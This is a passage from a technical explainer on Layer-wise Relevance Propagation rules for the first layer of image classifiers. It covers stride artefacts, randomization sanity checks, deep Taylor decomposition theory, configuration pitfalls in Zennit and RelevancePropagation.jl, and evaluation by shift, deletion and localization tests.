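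Under the w-squared rule, the grid depends on the filters. Suppose the squared weights along one axis rise evenly from 1 at the ends of an 11-pixel window to 6 in the middle. With a stride of 4, neighbouring pixels receive relevance in the ratio 9:10:9:8, which makes a weaker grid than the flat rule's 3:3:3:2. But if the filters' only nonzero weights are at their central pixel, only one pixel in 16 receives relevance, and the heatmap is a lattice of dots.

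The grid is partly accurate, since a pixel that lies in fewer windows feeds fewer neurons. But the pattern is the same for every photograph, so it doesn't help explain a particular prediction. A moving average over 4 by 4 pixels removes it from a CaffeNet heatmap because each average covers one full period of the pattern, but some detail is lost. Another way is to shift the image by 0 to 3 pixels in each direction, compute the 16 heatmaps, shift them back and average them. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a similar average over 50 transformed inputs to suppress the patch grid of an image transformer, which raises the computing time from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds per image.

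In the supplement to their paper, Montavon and colleagues admit that older LRP rules, such as the alpha-beta rule, gave sharper heatmaps with weaker stride artefacts and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. However, these rules needed different settings for each network. One setting of the alpha-beta rule worked well for CaffeNet but produced overly sparse heatmaps for GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance for the digits.

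The supplement leaves the reason for the sharper maps to future work. The factor $x_i$ may be part of the reason. The box rule gives relevance even to a pixel of exactly average colour, so the grid formed by the overlapping windows is easy to see in smooth areas. A rule that multiplies by the pixel's value gives such a pixel no relevance, and elsewhere the detail of the photograph hides the grid. But the older rules ran in every layer, so the upper layers may also account for some of the difference.

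### Does a sharp map show the model or the image?

If the factor $x_i$ is part of the explanation, a sharper heatmap is not necessarily better. Any map that multiplies by the pixel values of a photograph inherits its fine detail, whether or not the network used that detail.

To test where a heatmap's detail comes from, researchers replace trained weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again. Detail that survives can't come from what the network learned in those weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomizing one layer at a time left the structure of the input visible in maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), such maps showed the bird in a photograph no matter which layer of the classifier VGG-19 had random weights. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that using the z-rule in every layer of a network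 built from ReLU and max-pooling neurons gives exactly the gradient times the input, so these results also apply to the z-rule.

The same effect can appear in Zennit's tutorial, which by default applies a VGG-11 network with random weights to a photograph of a lighthouse. The network assigns the photograph to an unrelated class. If a lighthouse is recognisable in the resulting heatmaps, its shape comes from the photograph and the network's structure, because the network is untrained.

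Heatmaps can keep their structure after a model's weights are randomized even when the explanation method is sound. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that small activations are unlikely to contribute as much as large ones when random weights combine them. If only the upper layers are random, regions that strongly activate the lower layers will probably still contribute most to the output, so a correct explanation should still highlight them. Shortcuts between layers can have a similar effect. In the paper's test on the image classifier ResNet-34, randomizing one convolution barely changed the heatmap because most of the relevance bypassed that layer.

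Image contrast can affect the heatmap under all the first-layer rules. The w-squared and flat rules don't multiply by the pixel value, but they still distribute the relevance of neurons that fire more strongly where the image has contrast.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the randomization test in 2026, working from the output down until the whole network was random. For VGG-16 with the epsilon rule, the original and final heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.34 and an edge-structure similarity of 0.46. For an image transformer with the alpha-beta rule, the figures were 0.45 and 0.47. The heatmaps stayed this similar even though the routes that relevance takes through the network had become about as different as those of two unrelated networks.

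Both of these rules multiply by the pixel value in the first layer, which fits the idea that the image shows through. But the study never changed the first-layer rule on its own, so its results don't show how much of the surviving structure a box, w-squared or flat rule would have removed. Comparing Zennit's two ready-made combinations doesn't isolate the effect of the flat and box rules either, because the combinations also differ in the convolutional layers above. The tutorial lists rules by layer, which makes it easy to run a fair comparison by changing only the entry for the first convolution.

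Making a map sharper can make it less accurate. *Playing the Network Backward* has a setting that concentrates relevance on the strongest connections. For the image transformer, the version tuned for localization raised the share of relevance inside the object from 0.51 to 0.71. But it was less accurate about which pixels the prediction depended on, and small changes to the input altered its heatmaps far more. Gibaru and Nyiri saw something similar with their new rule, whose maps follow the edges and textures that the lower layers detect. When they tested the maps by blurring patches of the image, this rule was worse than the z-plus rule at identifying the important patches.

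Another test compares heatmaps for different classes in the same network. If a heatmap explains why the network chose one class, the map for another class should look different. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps for VGG-16's first and second choices on 50 photographs, ignoring the sign of the relevance. For every rule except the z-rule, the pixel rankings in the two maps were almost identical, with a correlation that rounds to 1.00. The z-rule's correlation was 0.76, but its maps were barely better than random ones at identifying important patches, so a map that changes with the class is not necessarily useful.

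They used each rule throughout the network, but the result still limits what a first-layer rule can do, because all the rules are linear in the relevance they receive. If the upper layers produce the same first-layer relevance for "cat" and "dog", apart from an overall factor, then the box, w-squared and flat rules will each give both classes the same heatmap, apart from that factor.

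## How far the mathematical derivation justifies the rules

Montavon and colleagues prove their results for a network that sums the outputs of one layer of ReLU neurons, none of which has a positive bias. For every such network, the w-squared rule conserves relevance and gives no pixel a negative value. The box rule does the same if the pixels stay within bounds that include zero. A heatmap with both properties is blank whenever the output is zero, because non-negative values that sum to zero must all be zero.

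Conserving relevance and keeping it non-negative requires little theory, since any rule that splits relevance into non-negative fractions adding up to one does both, including the flat rule. The Taylor expansion gives a reason for choosing particular fractions, because they divide up the exact difference between the neuron's output for the actual input and its output at a root point, where the output is zero. This reason fails if no valid root point exists or, in deeper networks, if a neuron's relevance doesn't behave like its output.

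### When the box contains a root

The corner that the box rule searches towards gives the lowest sum of any valid image. A neuron that is on for the actual image therefore has a root on the segment exactly when its sum at the corner is zero or negative:

$$\sum_i \left(l_i w_{ij}^+ + h_i w_{ij}^-\right) + b_j \le 0$$

If the left side is positive, the neuron is on for every valid image and the box contains no root at all.

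For the neuron with weights (−2, 1, 1) and bounds of 0 and 1, the corner is (1, 0, 0) and the weighted sum there is −2, so the root stays within the bounds if the bias is at most 2. With a bias of 3, the neuron outputs 4.5 for the picture (0, 0.5, 1) and 1 at the corner, so changing the pixels within the bounds can lower the output by at most 3.5. The box rule still distributes all 4.5, as (2.571, 0.643, 1.286). These shares imply a root of (1.286, −0.143, −0.286), with one pixel brighter than white and two darker than black. If the picture is the corner, conservation fails too, because the neuron has a relevance of 1 but every share is zero.

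Adding positive biases to the denominator, as Montavon and colleagues did for ImageNet networks, overcorrects in this example. The denominator rises from 3.5 to 6.5 and the bias absorbs 2.077 of the relevance, although the pixels account for all but 1. Adding the neuron's output at the corner instead gives a denominator of 4.5, and the pixels receive exactly 2, 0.5 and 1.

The sign of the bias is a poor test because it depends on how pixel values are coded. A neuron that computes 1 − x for a single pixel has a bias of 1 when black is 0 and white is 1. If preprocessing subtracts 1 from the pixel, the same neuron has a bias of zero. In both codings the neuron is off for a white pixel, which is what the corner condition requires. Checking this takes one calculation per filter, plus separate calculations at the image border, where padding cannot take its worst-case value.

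Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to the bias condition for another reason. The condition was meant to make the all-zero input a root. But a neuron with a bias of −1 has a gradient of zero at that input, so an expansion there would give every pixel zero relevance. This matters little for the box and w-squared rules, because their searches stop at the edge of the region where the neuron is active, and the expansion can use the gradient from the active side of that edge.

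### From one layer to many

In a one-layer network, a neuron's relevance is its output, which is a known function of the pixels. In a deep network, the relevance comes from the layers above. If they use the z-plus rule, it has the form

$$R_j = x_j\, c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k$$

where $x_j$ is the output of first-layer neuron j and k runs over the neurons above it. Montavon and colleagues treat the factor $c_j$ as constant, on the grounds that it depends mainly on higher layers and only weakly on the outputs in the layer itself. The relevance is then the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are all multiplied by $c_j$. The factor cancels out of the shares, so the one-layer rules carry over unchanged.

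A small network shows how this approximation can fail. First-layer neurons A and B have weights (−2, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and a top neuron adds their outputs and a bias of −1. For the picture (0, 0.5, 1), A outputs 1.5, B outputs 0.5 and the top neuron outputs 1. The z-plus rule gives A a relevance of 0.75, so A's factor is 0.5.

As the picture moves towards A's corner, the top neuron switches off one third of the way there, while A stays on until three sevenths. A's relevance therefore falls to zero before the picture reaches the root that the box rule uses. Expanding A's true relevance around the point where it first vanishes gives the pixels (0.111, 0, 0.222), which add up to less than half of A's relevance of 0.75. The rest is in higher-order terms, which deep Taylor decomposition ignores. The box rule gives (0.429, 0.107, 0.214), which conserves relevance but is not the expansion of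 A's true relevance.

Gibaru and Nyiri show that under the z-plus rule the factor can change even where no neuron switches on or off. The factor includes the fraction of each upper neuron's positive input that remains after subtracting the negative input, here (2 − 1)/2. If the upper layers use the z-rule, the factor is the gradient of the output, which in a ReLU network is constant until a neuron switches. But the gradient can be negative, so the heatmap can contain negative values.

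Montavon and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't assume a constant factor. They trained a small one-layer model to predict the relevance from the neuron outputs below it, kept its biases non-positive, and applied the rules to that model. Any error then comes from how well the model fits the relevance. On their digit network with two hidden layers, this version produced heatmaps about as good as those made with the constant factor. This gives some support for assuming a constant factor in a shallow network, but they used only the constant factor for the much deeper ImageNet classifiers.

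### Root points and linear regions

A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions, within which its gradient is constant. A first-order Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. This requirement still applies when the expansion is done layer by layer. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the valid region for a layer's root points is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer. In the small network, the box rule's root for A violates the requirement because the top neuron switches off between the input and the root.

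Sixt and Landgraf also prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance between input and root. If the roots move with the input, the result also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any heatmap. They therefore call the theory under-constrained and contrast it with Shapley values, a method from game theory that is the only one to satisfy a particular set of four axioms.

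The box and w-squared roots do move with the image. However, in the formula that Sixt and Landgraf derive, a root's movement affects only the layers below it, and there are none below the first. The first-layer root matters only through its distance from the image, but this still leaves a great deal of freedom. For the neuron with weights (−2, 1, 1), no bias and the picture (0, 0.5, 1), all of these roots are valid pictures:

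| Search | Root | Distance from the picture | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | (0.5, 0.25, 0.75) | 0.61 | (1, 0.25, 0.25) |
| box | (0.429, 0.286, 0.571) | 0.64 | (0.857, 0.214, 0.429) |
| equal shares, as in the flat rule | (0.25, 0, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| first pixel only | (0.75, 0.5, 1) | 0.75 | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| z | (0, 0, 0) | 1.12 | (0, 0.5, 1) |

Every expansion in the table is exact, and every heatmap is non-negative and conserves relevance. The nearest valid root gives the w-squared result here, but to keep the search simple, the box rule does not require the nearest root.

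Sixt and Landgraf also measured how often root points fall outside the input's linear region. They drew 1,000 random inputs for an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases, and tested the z, gamma, w-squared and z-plus rules. A root point in the same region as the input must have the same gradient, but every rule produced some root points with a different gradient. For the gamma rule, only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% left the network's output unchanged, so they could not explain that output.

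One network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but because this network was untrained, the result is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in trained image classifiers. The experiment also left out the box and flat rules.

A related dispute concerns the upper layers. In 2020, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed that repeated use of the z-plus rule makes a heatmap nearly independent of the class it is meant to explain. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and after many steps almost any starting relevance ends up distributed in the same proportions. Samek, who helped develop deep Taylor decomposition, replied with Arras and Osman in 2022. In their tests on CLEVR, a collection of questions about pictures of simple objects, the z-plus rule highlighted the right objects. They suggested that the problem might dominate only in very deep networks.

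Sixt and Landgraf then trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The maps looked the same when a wrong answer was explained, but asking a different question moved the relevance to other objects. The question affects neuron outputs throughout the upper part of the network, so a map can highlight the right object without depending on the answer, and no first-layer rule can restore that dependence.

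Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutional ones, which makes the maps vary with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this improvement but argue that the convolutional part still produces a fixed map that the layers above can only rescale, for example in an 8 by 8 grid. For choosing rules in general, a 2019 overview by Montavon, Samek and others advises users to inspect the network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This advice is sensible in practice but doesn't justify the rules mathematically.

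### Signal and noise

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans and colleagues (2016) dispute choosing root points by the range of the inputs. They model the data as a signal multiplied by one fixed pattern, plus noise with patterns of its own. A neuron that detects the signal must respond to the signal's pattern and cancel the noise patterns, so its weights also depend on the noise and generally don't point in the direction in which the signal changes the data.

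Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a background hum, and another records only the hum, at a tenth of the strength. A neuron with weights (1, −10) recovers the signal exactly. The w-squared rule gives the second sensor 100/101 of the relevance, or about 99%, although that sensor records no signal. Standardising the inputs lowers its share to 33% if the signal and hum are independent and have equal variance.

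With a signal of 2 and a hum of 3, the readings are (5, 0.3). The nearest root is (4.98, 0.498), where the signal is 0 and the hum has risen from 3 to 4.98. Kindermans and colleagues would search along the signal's pattern, (1, 0), and reach (3, 0.3), where the hum is unchanged, so all the relevance goes to the first sensor. The box rule has the same weakness as the nearest-root search. With bounds of 0 and 10 for the first sensor and 0 and 1 for the second, it gives the second sensor 58% of the relevance.

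Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. The neuron uses the second sensor, since its output would jump from 2 to 5 if that sensor failed and read zero. The w-squared rule is defensible as a description of what the neuron computes, but it can badly mislead someone looking for the signal in the data.

Kindermans and colleagues estimate the signal's pattern by regressing each input on the neuron's sum over many examples. This needs data as well as a trained network, and they simplify it by treating the neurons as independent. They tested an adapted version on handwritten digits with increasing noise, using a network with 200 hidden neurons. They compared it with the z-rule and a variant of the w-squared rule that skips inputs of exactly zero. With noise added, almost no pixel is exactly zero, so in the first layer this variant is practically the w-squared rule.

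The z-rule's heatmaps were crisp without noise but deteriorated as the noise increased. Those from the w-squared variant and the learned directions were much more stable. The w-squared variant spread positive relevance over the entire image, while the learned directions concentrated it in the centre, where the digits differ. The learned directions also marked the gaps in a "4" that would turn it into a "9" or an "8" if filled. Kindermans and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and they judged the heatmaps by eye, without a known correct answer to compare them with.

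### Two interpretations from 2026

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, from August 2026, treats the choice of root as a choice of which question the attribution answers. Every attribution explains a difference from some reference, and choosing an LRP rule implicitly chooses a separate reference for each neuron. For example, the positive-only version of the alpha-beta rule moves only the positively contributing inputs towards zero, so negatively contributing inputs keep their values and receive no relevance.

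The paper warns that users can easily overlook this choice because it is built into the rule. In its Lorenz-63 tests, scores from multiplying the input by the gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the epsilon and gamma rules, but only 0.68 with those from the positive-only rule. The paper doesn't discuss special first-layer rules, but its argument extends naturally to the box and w-squared rules, which have explicit root points. The argument fits the flat rule less well, because that rule gives relevance to zero-weight inputs, which no root point can justify.

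In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri derived LRP from an optimisation problem related to optimal transport, the theory of moving quantities from one place to another as efficiently as possible. They consider all the ways of sending relevance from the output to the inputs without losing any at a hidden neuron. At each neuron, they use relative entropy to compare the proportions in which relevance leaves with a reference set of proportions. Relative entropy is zero only when the two sets are equal. The only best solution uses the reference proportions at every neuron. This solution is the z-rule if the reference is each input times its weight, and the z-plus rule if the reference keeps only the positive products.

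The solution is unique only because the reference already specifies how to divide the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not select a reference or guarantee that the resulting explanation is faithful to the network. Comparing amounts of relevance instead of proportions gives a different unique solution, the Sinkhorn rule, which did worse than the z-plus rule in their patch-blurring test.

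Their paper doesn't examine the box, w-squared or flat rules either. The theorem allows other references, so it could use the shares from these rules, except that inputs of exactly zero receive no relevance, as under every rule in this theory. For the picture (0, 0.5, 1), the box reference gives relevances of (0, 0.5, 1), the same as the z-rule, and the w-squared and flat references both give (0, 0.75, 0.75). Adding 1 to every pixel and bound restores the usual results for all three rules.

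## Checking a heatmap and finding faults

Most mistakes in setting up a first-layer rule produce no error message. The heatmap still has the right size, and the object in the photograph usually still stands out, because the upper layers roughly determine where relevance goes. The quickest checks should come first: whether the first layer has the intended rule, whether the bounds fit the inputs, and whether the heatmap stays about the same when the input coding changes. Deletion and localization tests should come later because they take longer and their scores mean little if the setup is wrong.

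### Attaching the rule to the right layer

Two libraries offer all three rules under similar names:

| Rule | Zennit (Python) | RelevancePropagation.jl (Julia) |
|---|---|---|
| box | ZBox(low, high) | ZBoxRule(low, high) |
| w-squared | WSquare() | WSquareRule() |
| flat | Flat() | FlatRule() |

Other packages offer fewer first-layer rules. The manual page for the R package innsight, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, lists only the z-rule, the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule. iNNvestigate, a library for Keras networks, includes a bounded version of deep Taylor decomposition.

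According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the library is built on PyTorch, which computes gradients by passing numbers backwards through the layers. Zennit overwrites this calculation to pass back relevances instead. A user can attach a rule to a single layer or use a composite, which assigns rules to layers by type or name. The ready-made composite EpsilonGammaBox applies the box rule to the first layer, and EpsilonPlusFlat applies the flat rule there. The guide lists no ready-made composite with the w-squared rule, so the user has to add it.

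If no rule matches a layer, Zennit leaves the ordinary gradient in place. In the running example, with weights (−2, 1, 1) and a relevance of 1.5, the pixels then receive 1.5 times the weights, or (−3, 1.5, 1.5). These values add up to zero instead of 1.5, so checking the heatmap's sum reveals the mistake.

A heatmap should add up to about the relevance assigned to the chosen output at the start, which isn't always the network's score. RelevancePropagation.jl sets this starting relevance to 1 by default, so its heatmaps should add up to about 1. Zennit's guide also starts its examples from 1. A user who wants the total to match the score has to start from the score instead.

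Biases can also change the total. Zennit's WSquare rule includes the squared bias in the denominator unless the user sets the bias to zero. If the neuron in the running example had a bias of −1, the denominator would be 7 instead of 6, and 14% of the relevance would be lost. RelevancePropagation.jl leaves the bias out of its w-squared rule, and the bias cancels in its box rule.

#### When a normalization layer comes first

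Some networks normalise the image internally, with a batch normalisation layer before the first convolution. In a trained network, this layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another.

The two libraries differ when a model starts with a normalization layer. Zennit applies its first-layer rule once, to the first layer of a matching type, so the box rule skips the normalization layer and goes to the convolution. That is the right layer, but bounds of 0 and 1 are wrong there because the convolution receives normalized values. The ready-made combinations in RelevancePropagation.jl can apply a first-layer rule only to the model's first layer. If that is a normalization layer, the convolution after it gets the same rule as the later convolutions.

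Suppose the normalization layer subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and multiplies the result by 4, and the neuron's weights are (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to compensate. The picture (0, 0.5, 1) reaches the neuron as (−2, 0, 2), and the neuron still outputs 1.5. With bounds of −2 and 2, the box rule gives the usual (0.857, 0.214, 0.429). The relevance then has to pass through the normalization layer:

| Rule for the normalization layer | Relevance of the pixels | Total |
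|---|---|---|
| Pass relevance on unchanged | 0.857, 0.214, 0.429 | 1.5 |
| None (ordinary gradient) | 3.429, 0.857, 1.714 | 6 |
| z-rule, with the bias in the denominator | 0, division by zero, 0.857 | undefined |

Passing relevance on unchanged is correct because each normalized value comes from only one pixel, so there is no relevance to divide between pixels. Zennit calls this rule Pass, and its guide shows how to assign it to normalization layers. The ready-made combinations in RelevancePropagation.jl do this automatically. The box rule's bounds come from running a black image and a white image through the normalization layer. If the layer multiplies a channel by a negative number, white gets the lower value, so the lower bound should be the smaller of the two results.

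The alternative is to merge the normalization layer into a neighbouring one. LRP can give different results for two consecutive linear layers than for a single layer that computes the same function, so libraries often merge such layers before applying LRP. RelevancePropagation.jl merges a normalization layer only into the layer before it, so it can't merge one at the start of a network.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) give formulas for merging the normalisation layer into the layer after it, but warn that this causes a problem with padding. Before the merger, the convolution pads the normalised image with zeros, where zero might mean an average colour, but afterwards it pads the raw image, where zero means black. To keep the outputs the same, the bias would have to change near the border, which an ordinary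 convolution doesn't allow. Leaving the normalisation layer in place avoids this problem.

#### When there is a second input

A network that answers questions about pictures has two inputs, the image and the question, and therefore two first layers. Zennit applies its special first-layer rule to only one of them. The other gets the ordinary rule for its layer type, such as the epsilon rule, and its zero-valued inputs receive no relevance. If the question encoder comes first in the model, Zennit may apply the box rule meant for pixels to it.

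The remedy is to assign the rules by name in Zennit, or by position in RelevancePropagation.jl. The Julia library also prints each layer beside its rule when the user sets up the analysis, so a missed layer is easy to see.

The graph that PyTorch and TensorFlow record for computing gradients can help find all the first layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which builds an LRP method on this graph, points out that the backward pass ends at the data inputs and the model's parameters. Every operation that reads a data input needs a suitable input rule. Conservation then holds for all the inputs together, so if a model takes an image and a question, the user has to add their relevance totals before comparing the sum with the output.

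### Bounds that do not fit the inputs

Suppose someone adds a preprocessing step that subtracts 0.5 from every pixel, but leaves the bounds at 0 and 1. The picture in the running example becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and the box rule computes these shares:

- first pixel: (−0.5 − 1) × (−2) = 3
- second pixel: (0 − 0) × 1 = 0
- third pixel: (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0.5

The pixels receive (1.286, 0, 0.214) instead of (0.857, 0.214, 0.429). The grey pixel loses all its relevance, and the white pixel loses half. The total is still 1.5 because the rule divides by the sum of the shares, so a conservation check can't detect this error.

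Negative values can sometimes reveal wrong bounds, because the box rule never turns positive relevance into negative relevance when the bounds are correct. Suppose the second pixel is darker, so that the picture changes from (0, 0.2, 1) to (−0.5, −0.3, 0.5) after the shift. The shares are then 3, −0.3 and 0.5. The neuron has a relevance of 1.2, so the second pixel receives a relevance of about −0.11.

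The same mistake produces many negative shares with ImageNet photographs. If the bounds stay at 0 and 1 after normalization, a red intensity below 0.485 gets a negative share through every positive weight, and a red intensity above 0.714 gets a negative share through every negative weight.

Negative values in a complete heatmap are weaker evidence of a first-layer error, because the upper layers may have produced them. Testing the first layer alone is better. This means attaching the box rule to it, giving every neuron a relevance of 1, and looking for negative pixels. The test can still miss an error when a pixel feeds into hundreds of neurons and the positive shares it receives outweigh the negative ones. Comparing the inputs with the bounds directly is more reliable, and the program can stop whenever a value lies outside them.

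That comparison still misses bounds that are too wide. The table shows four mistakes in the running example:

| Setup | Relevance of the pixels |
|---|---|
| Correct bounds | 0.857, 0.214, 0.429 |
| Pixels shifted by −0.5, bounds still 0 and 1 | 1.286, 0, 0.214 |
| Bounds of −3 and 3 for pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.667, 0.389, 0.444 |
| Bounds of 0 and 255 for pixels from 0 to 1 | 1.496, 0.001, 0.003 |
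| Lower and upper bounds swapped | 0, 1.5, 0 |

Every row adds up to 1.5, and none contains a negative value. Swapping the bounds makes every share zero or negative, so dividing by their negative sum gives fractions that are zero or positive. The rule then compares the picture with the image that activates the neuron most, and the grey pixel gets all the relevance because it is the only pixel that differs from that image.

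Bounds of −3 and 3 are an easy mistake to make because both libraries' manuals use them in examples. They are reasonable for Zennit's example, which uses random numbers as input. Normalised ImageNet values also fall within these bounds, so a range check does not catch the mistake. But a black pixel has a red value of −2.118, and its contribution through a positive weight should be zero. With a lower bound of −3, that contribution becomes 0.882 times the weight.

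Preprocessing a black image and a white image will reveal all of these mistakes. The black image should then equal the lower bounds exactly and the white image the upper bounds, or the reverse if preprocessing inverts the colours. The Zennit tutorial computes the bounds with the same function that normalises the photographs, so its bounds pass this test automatically.

### Shifting the inputs

The shift test checks whether a heatmap depends on which value zero stands for. It has four steps:

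1. Subtract a constant c from every input value, and from both bounds if the first layer uses the box rule.
2. Add c times the sum of a neuron's weights to the bias of that neuron, for every neuron in the first layer.
3. Confirm that the network's outputs have not changed.
4. Compute the heatmap again and compare it with the original.

If the first layer pads the image with zeros, it has to pad with −c during the test. Otherwise, the outputs near the border change and step 3 fails.

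With c = 0.5, the z-rule's heatmap for the running example changes from (0, 0.5, 1) to (1, 0, 0.5). The w-squared rule still gives (1, 0.25, 0.25) and the flat rule still gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The box rule gives the same result as before if its bounds moved with the pixels. If it gives (1.286, 0, 0.214), part of the program is still using the old bounds.

#### The benchmark with circles and squares

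Mamalakis and colleagues ran this test on their network for comparing circular and square frames. The correct explanation of the answer "square" follows from the task. Each pixel in a square frame should count as +1, each pixel in a circular frame as −1, and the background as 0.

They compared several methods with this answer on example images. In one, the square frames covered 270 pixels and the circular frame covered 180.

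| Method | Correlation with the known answer | Heatmap after subtracting 1 from every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule in fully connected layers, positive-only rule in convolutions | 0.8 to 0.9 | Frames empty |
| The same, with the flat rule in the lowest layer or layers | About 0.7 | Similar to before |
| z-rule in every layer | 0.5 to 0.6 | Frames empty |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.1 to 0.2 | Frames empty |
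| Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values | 0.5 to 0.6 | Similar to before |

The positive-only rule scores very low because it gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so it marks the circles as evidence for "square" too. The first layer has little to do with this. Using the z-rule in the fully connected layers restores the difference in sign, which the convolutions then pass down to the pixels.

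The correlations come from a few examples. Mamalakis and colleagues also calculated them for many images and found that the same methods ranked highest and lowest, but they did not publish the distribution.

They did not test the box or w-squared rules. The formulas guarantee that both rules pass the shift test, provided the box rule's bounds shift too, but their correlation with the known answer is unknown. Like the flat rule, both would probably lose some accuracy because they spread relevance past the outlines of the frames.

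#### Atmospheric rivers

The second experiment used simulated weather maps from the ClimateNet collection. The network had to decide whether a map contained zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. Each map had 192 by 192 points and three channels: the east–west wind, the north–south wind and the amount of water vapour. Mamalakis and colleagues standardised each channel, so zero stood for its average value.

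The z-rule's heatmap for a map with two atmospheric rivers was too noisy to interpret. This network was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames, and gradients become noisier with depth. The composite with the positive-only rule in its convolutions highlighted the two wind patterns associated with the rivers. Using the flat rule in the lowest layers produced a heatmap with two areas that closely matched those experts had marked.

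That match is encouraging but doesn't confirm the explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues note that the network may use information from outside the marked areas, so the experts' map is not a known correct answer for the heatmap. The network was also right for only 62% of the test maps, after training on 2,370 examples. Because the flat rule gives all three channels the same heatmap, it can't show whether the network relied on wind or on water vapour.

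#### When zero is the right reference

A method that fails the shift test may still be the best one for a particular dataset. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points, where zero meant the long-term average at that point. They defined the quantity to predict as the sum of a separate contribution from each point, and a value of zero always contributed zero.

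A fully connected network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in this function. Over 100,000 test maps, the z-rule's heatmaps had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. Changing the temperatures from anomalies to kelvins would have ruined this result, because zero would no longer have meant "average".

Passing the shift test does not guarantee a good heatmap either. The flat rule would have passed on this network because it would have given all 458 points the same relevance, whatever their temperatures. The test shows whether a heatmap depends on zero, and the user then has to decide whether zero is a sensible reference for the data.

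A much smaller change to the input reveals a different fault, division by a number close to zero. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the inputs of VGG-16. The z-rule's heatmap changed by 1.5%, while the other rules' heatmaps changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. They applied each rule to the whole network, but the same test can compare two first-layer rules if everything above the first layer stays the same.

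### Scores from deletion and localization tests

Deletion tests replace pixels in order of relevance and measure how quickly the network's output falls. Localization tests measure how much of the relevance lies on an object that people have outlined. Scoring a first-layer rule requires two sets of heatmaps that differ only in that rule, and very few studies have them.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues provide the closest comparison for photographs, and their localization results for a flat first layer were mixed. The benchmark with circles and squares is a second comparison, although its flat version may have changed more than one layer.

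Other studies report scores for networks with a special first-layer rule, but vary something else:

- *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used the box rule in the first convolution of every version. It varied gamma, the extra weight on positive connections, from 0 to 0.25 in the other convolutions, and found that higher values localized objects well.
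- Pahde and colleagues searched for the best gamma values for groups of layers, without testing the first-layer rule separately.
- *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) ran deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. It varied gamma and the weight on negative contributions.
- Beylier and colleagues used the w-squared rule in every experiment, so their results contain no comparison with another first-layer rule.

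*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* describes the flat rule's loss of fidelity as minimal. Its deletion tests don't measure this loss, because they switch off features in hidden layers, and the first-layer rule doesn't affect the relevance of those features.

No published score appears to isolate the first layer for the box and w-squared rules. The best evidence is still the visual comparison by Montavon and colleagues, which used digits beside a distractor.

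#### Why these tests say little about the first layer

Localization tests are an imprecise way to check a first-layer rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* used a test that arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and measures how much positive relevance falls on the photograph of the class being explained. A first-layer rule can move relevance between photographs only at their shared edges. It can still affect the score if the first layer receives both positive and negative relevance, because blurring makes some of the two cancel.

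Deletion tests that replace whole patches have a similar limitation. If a patch is 16 pixels wide and a window is 3 pixels wide, most of the relevance stays in the same patch under any conservative rule. Replacing single pixels is more sensitive to the first-layer rule, but the result then depends on the replacement value. Pahde and colleagues mention black and the average colour as common choices. The running example shows how much this matters:

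| Replacement value | Fall in output when replacing the black, grey or white pixel alone |
|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Medium grey (0.5) | 1, 0, 0.5 |
| White (1) | 1.5, −0.5, 0 |

Replacing pixels with black gives results identical to the z-rule's heatmap in the original coding, and replacing them with medium grey gives results identical to its heatmap after the shift by 0.5. Replacing them with white lowers the output only for the black pixel, which favours the box and w-squared rules because they rank that pixel first.

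A deletion test replaces pixels with a chosen value, and it favours rules that use the same value as their reference. On normalised ImageNet photographs, replacing pixels with the average colour favours the z-rule over the box rule, because that colour is the z-rule's reference. Running the test with several replacement values shows whether one rule is better for all of them.

Pahde and colleagues point out that localization scores can also mislead because most objects in ImageNet photographs are near the centre. A method that always highlights the centre can score well without using the network at all. They therefore repeated their experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012. A simpler precaution is to score a fixed blob in the middle of the image alongside the heatmaps. The blob's score will vary between samples of photographs, and if changing the first-layer rule improves the heatmaps' score by less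 than this variation, the improvement may be due to chance.
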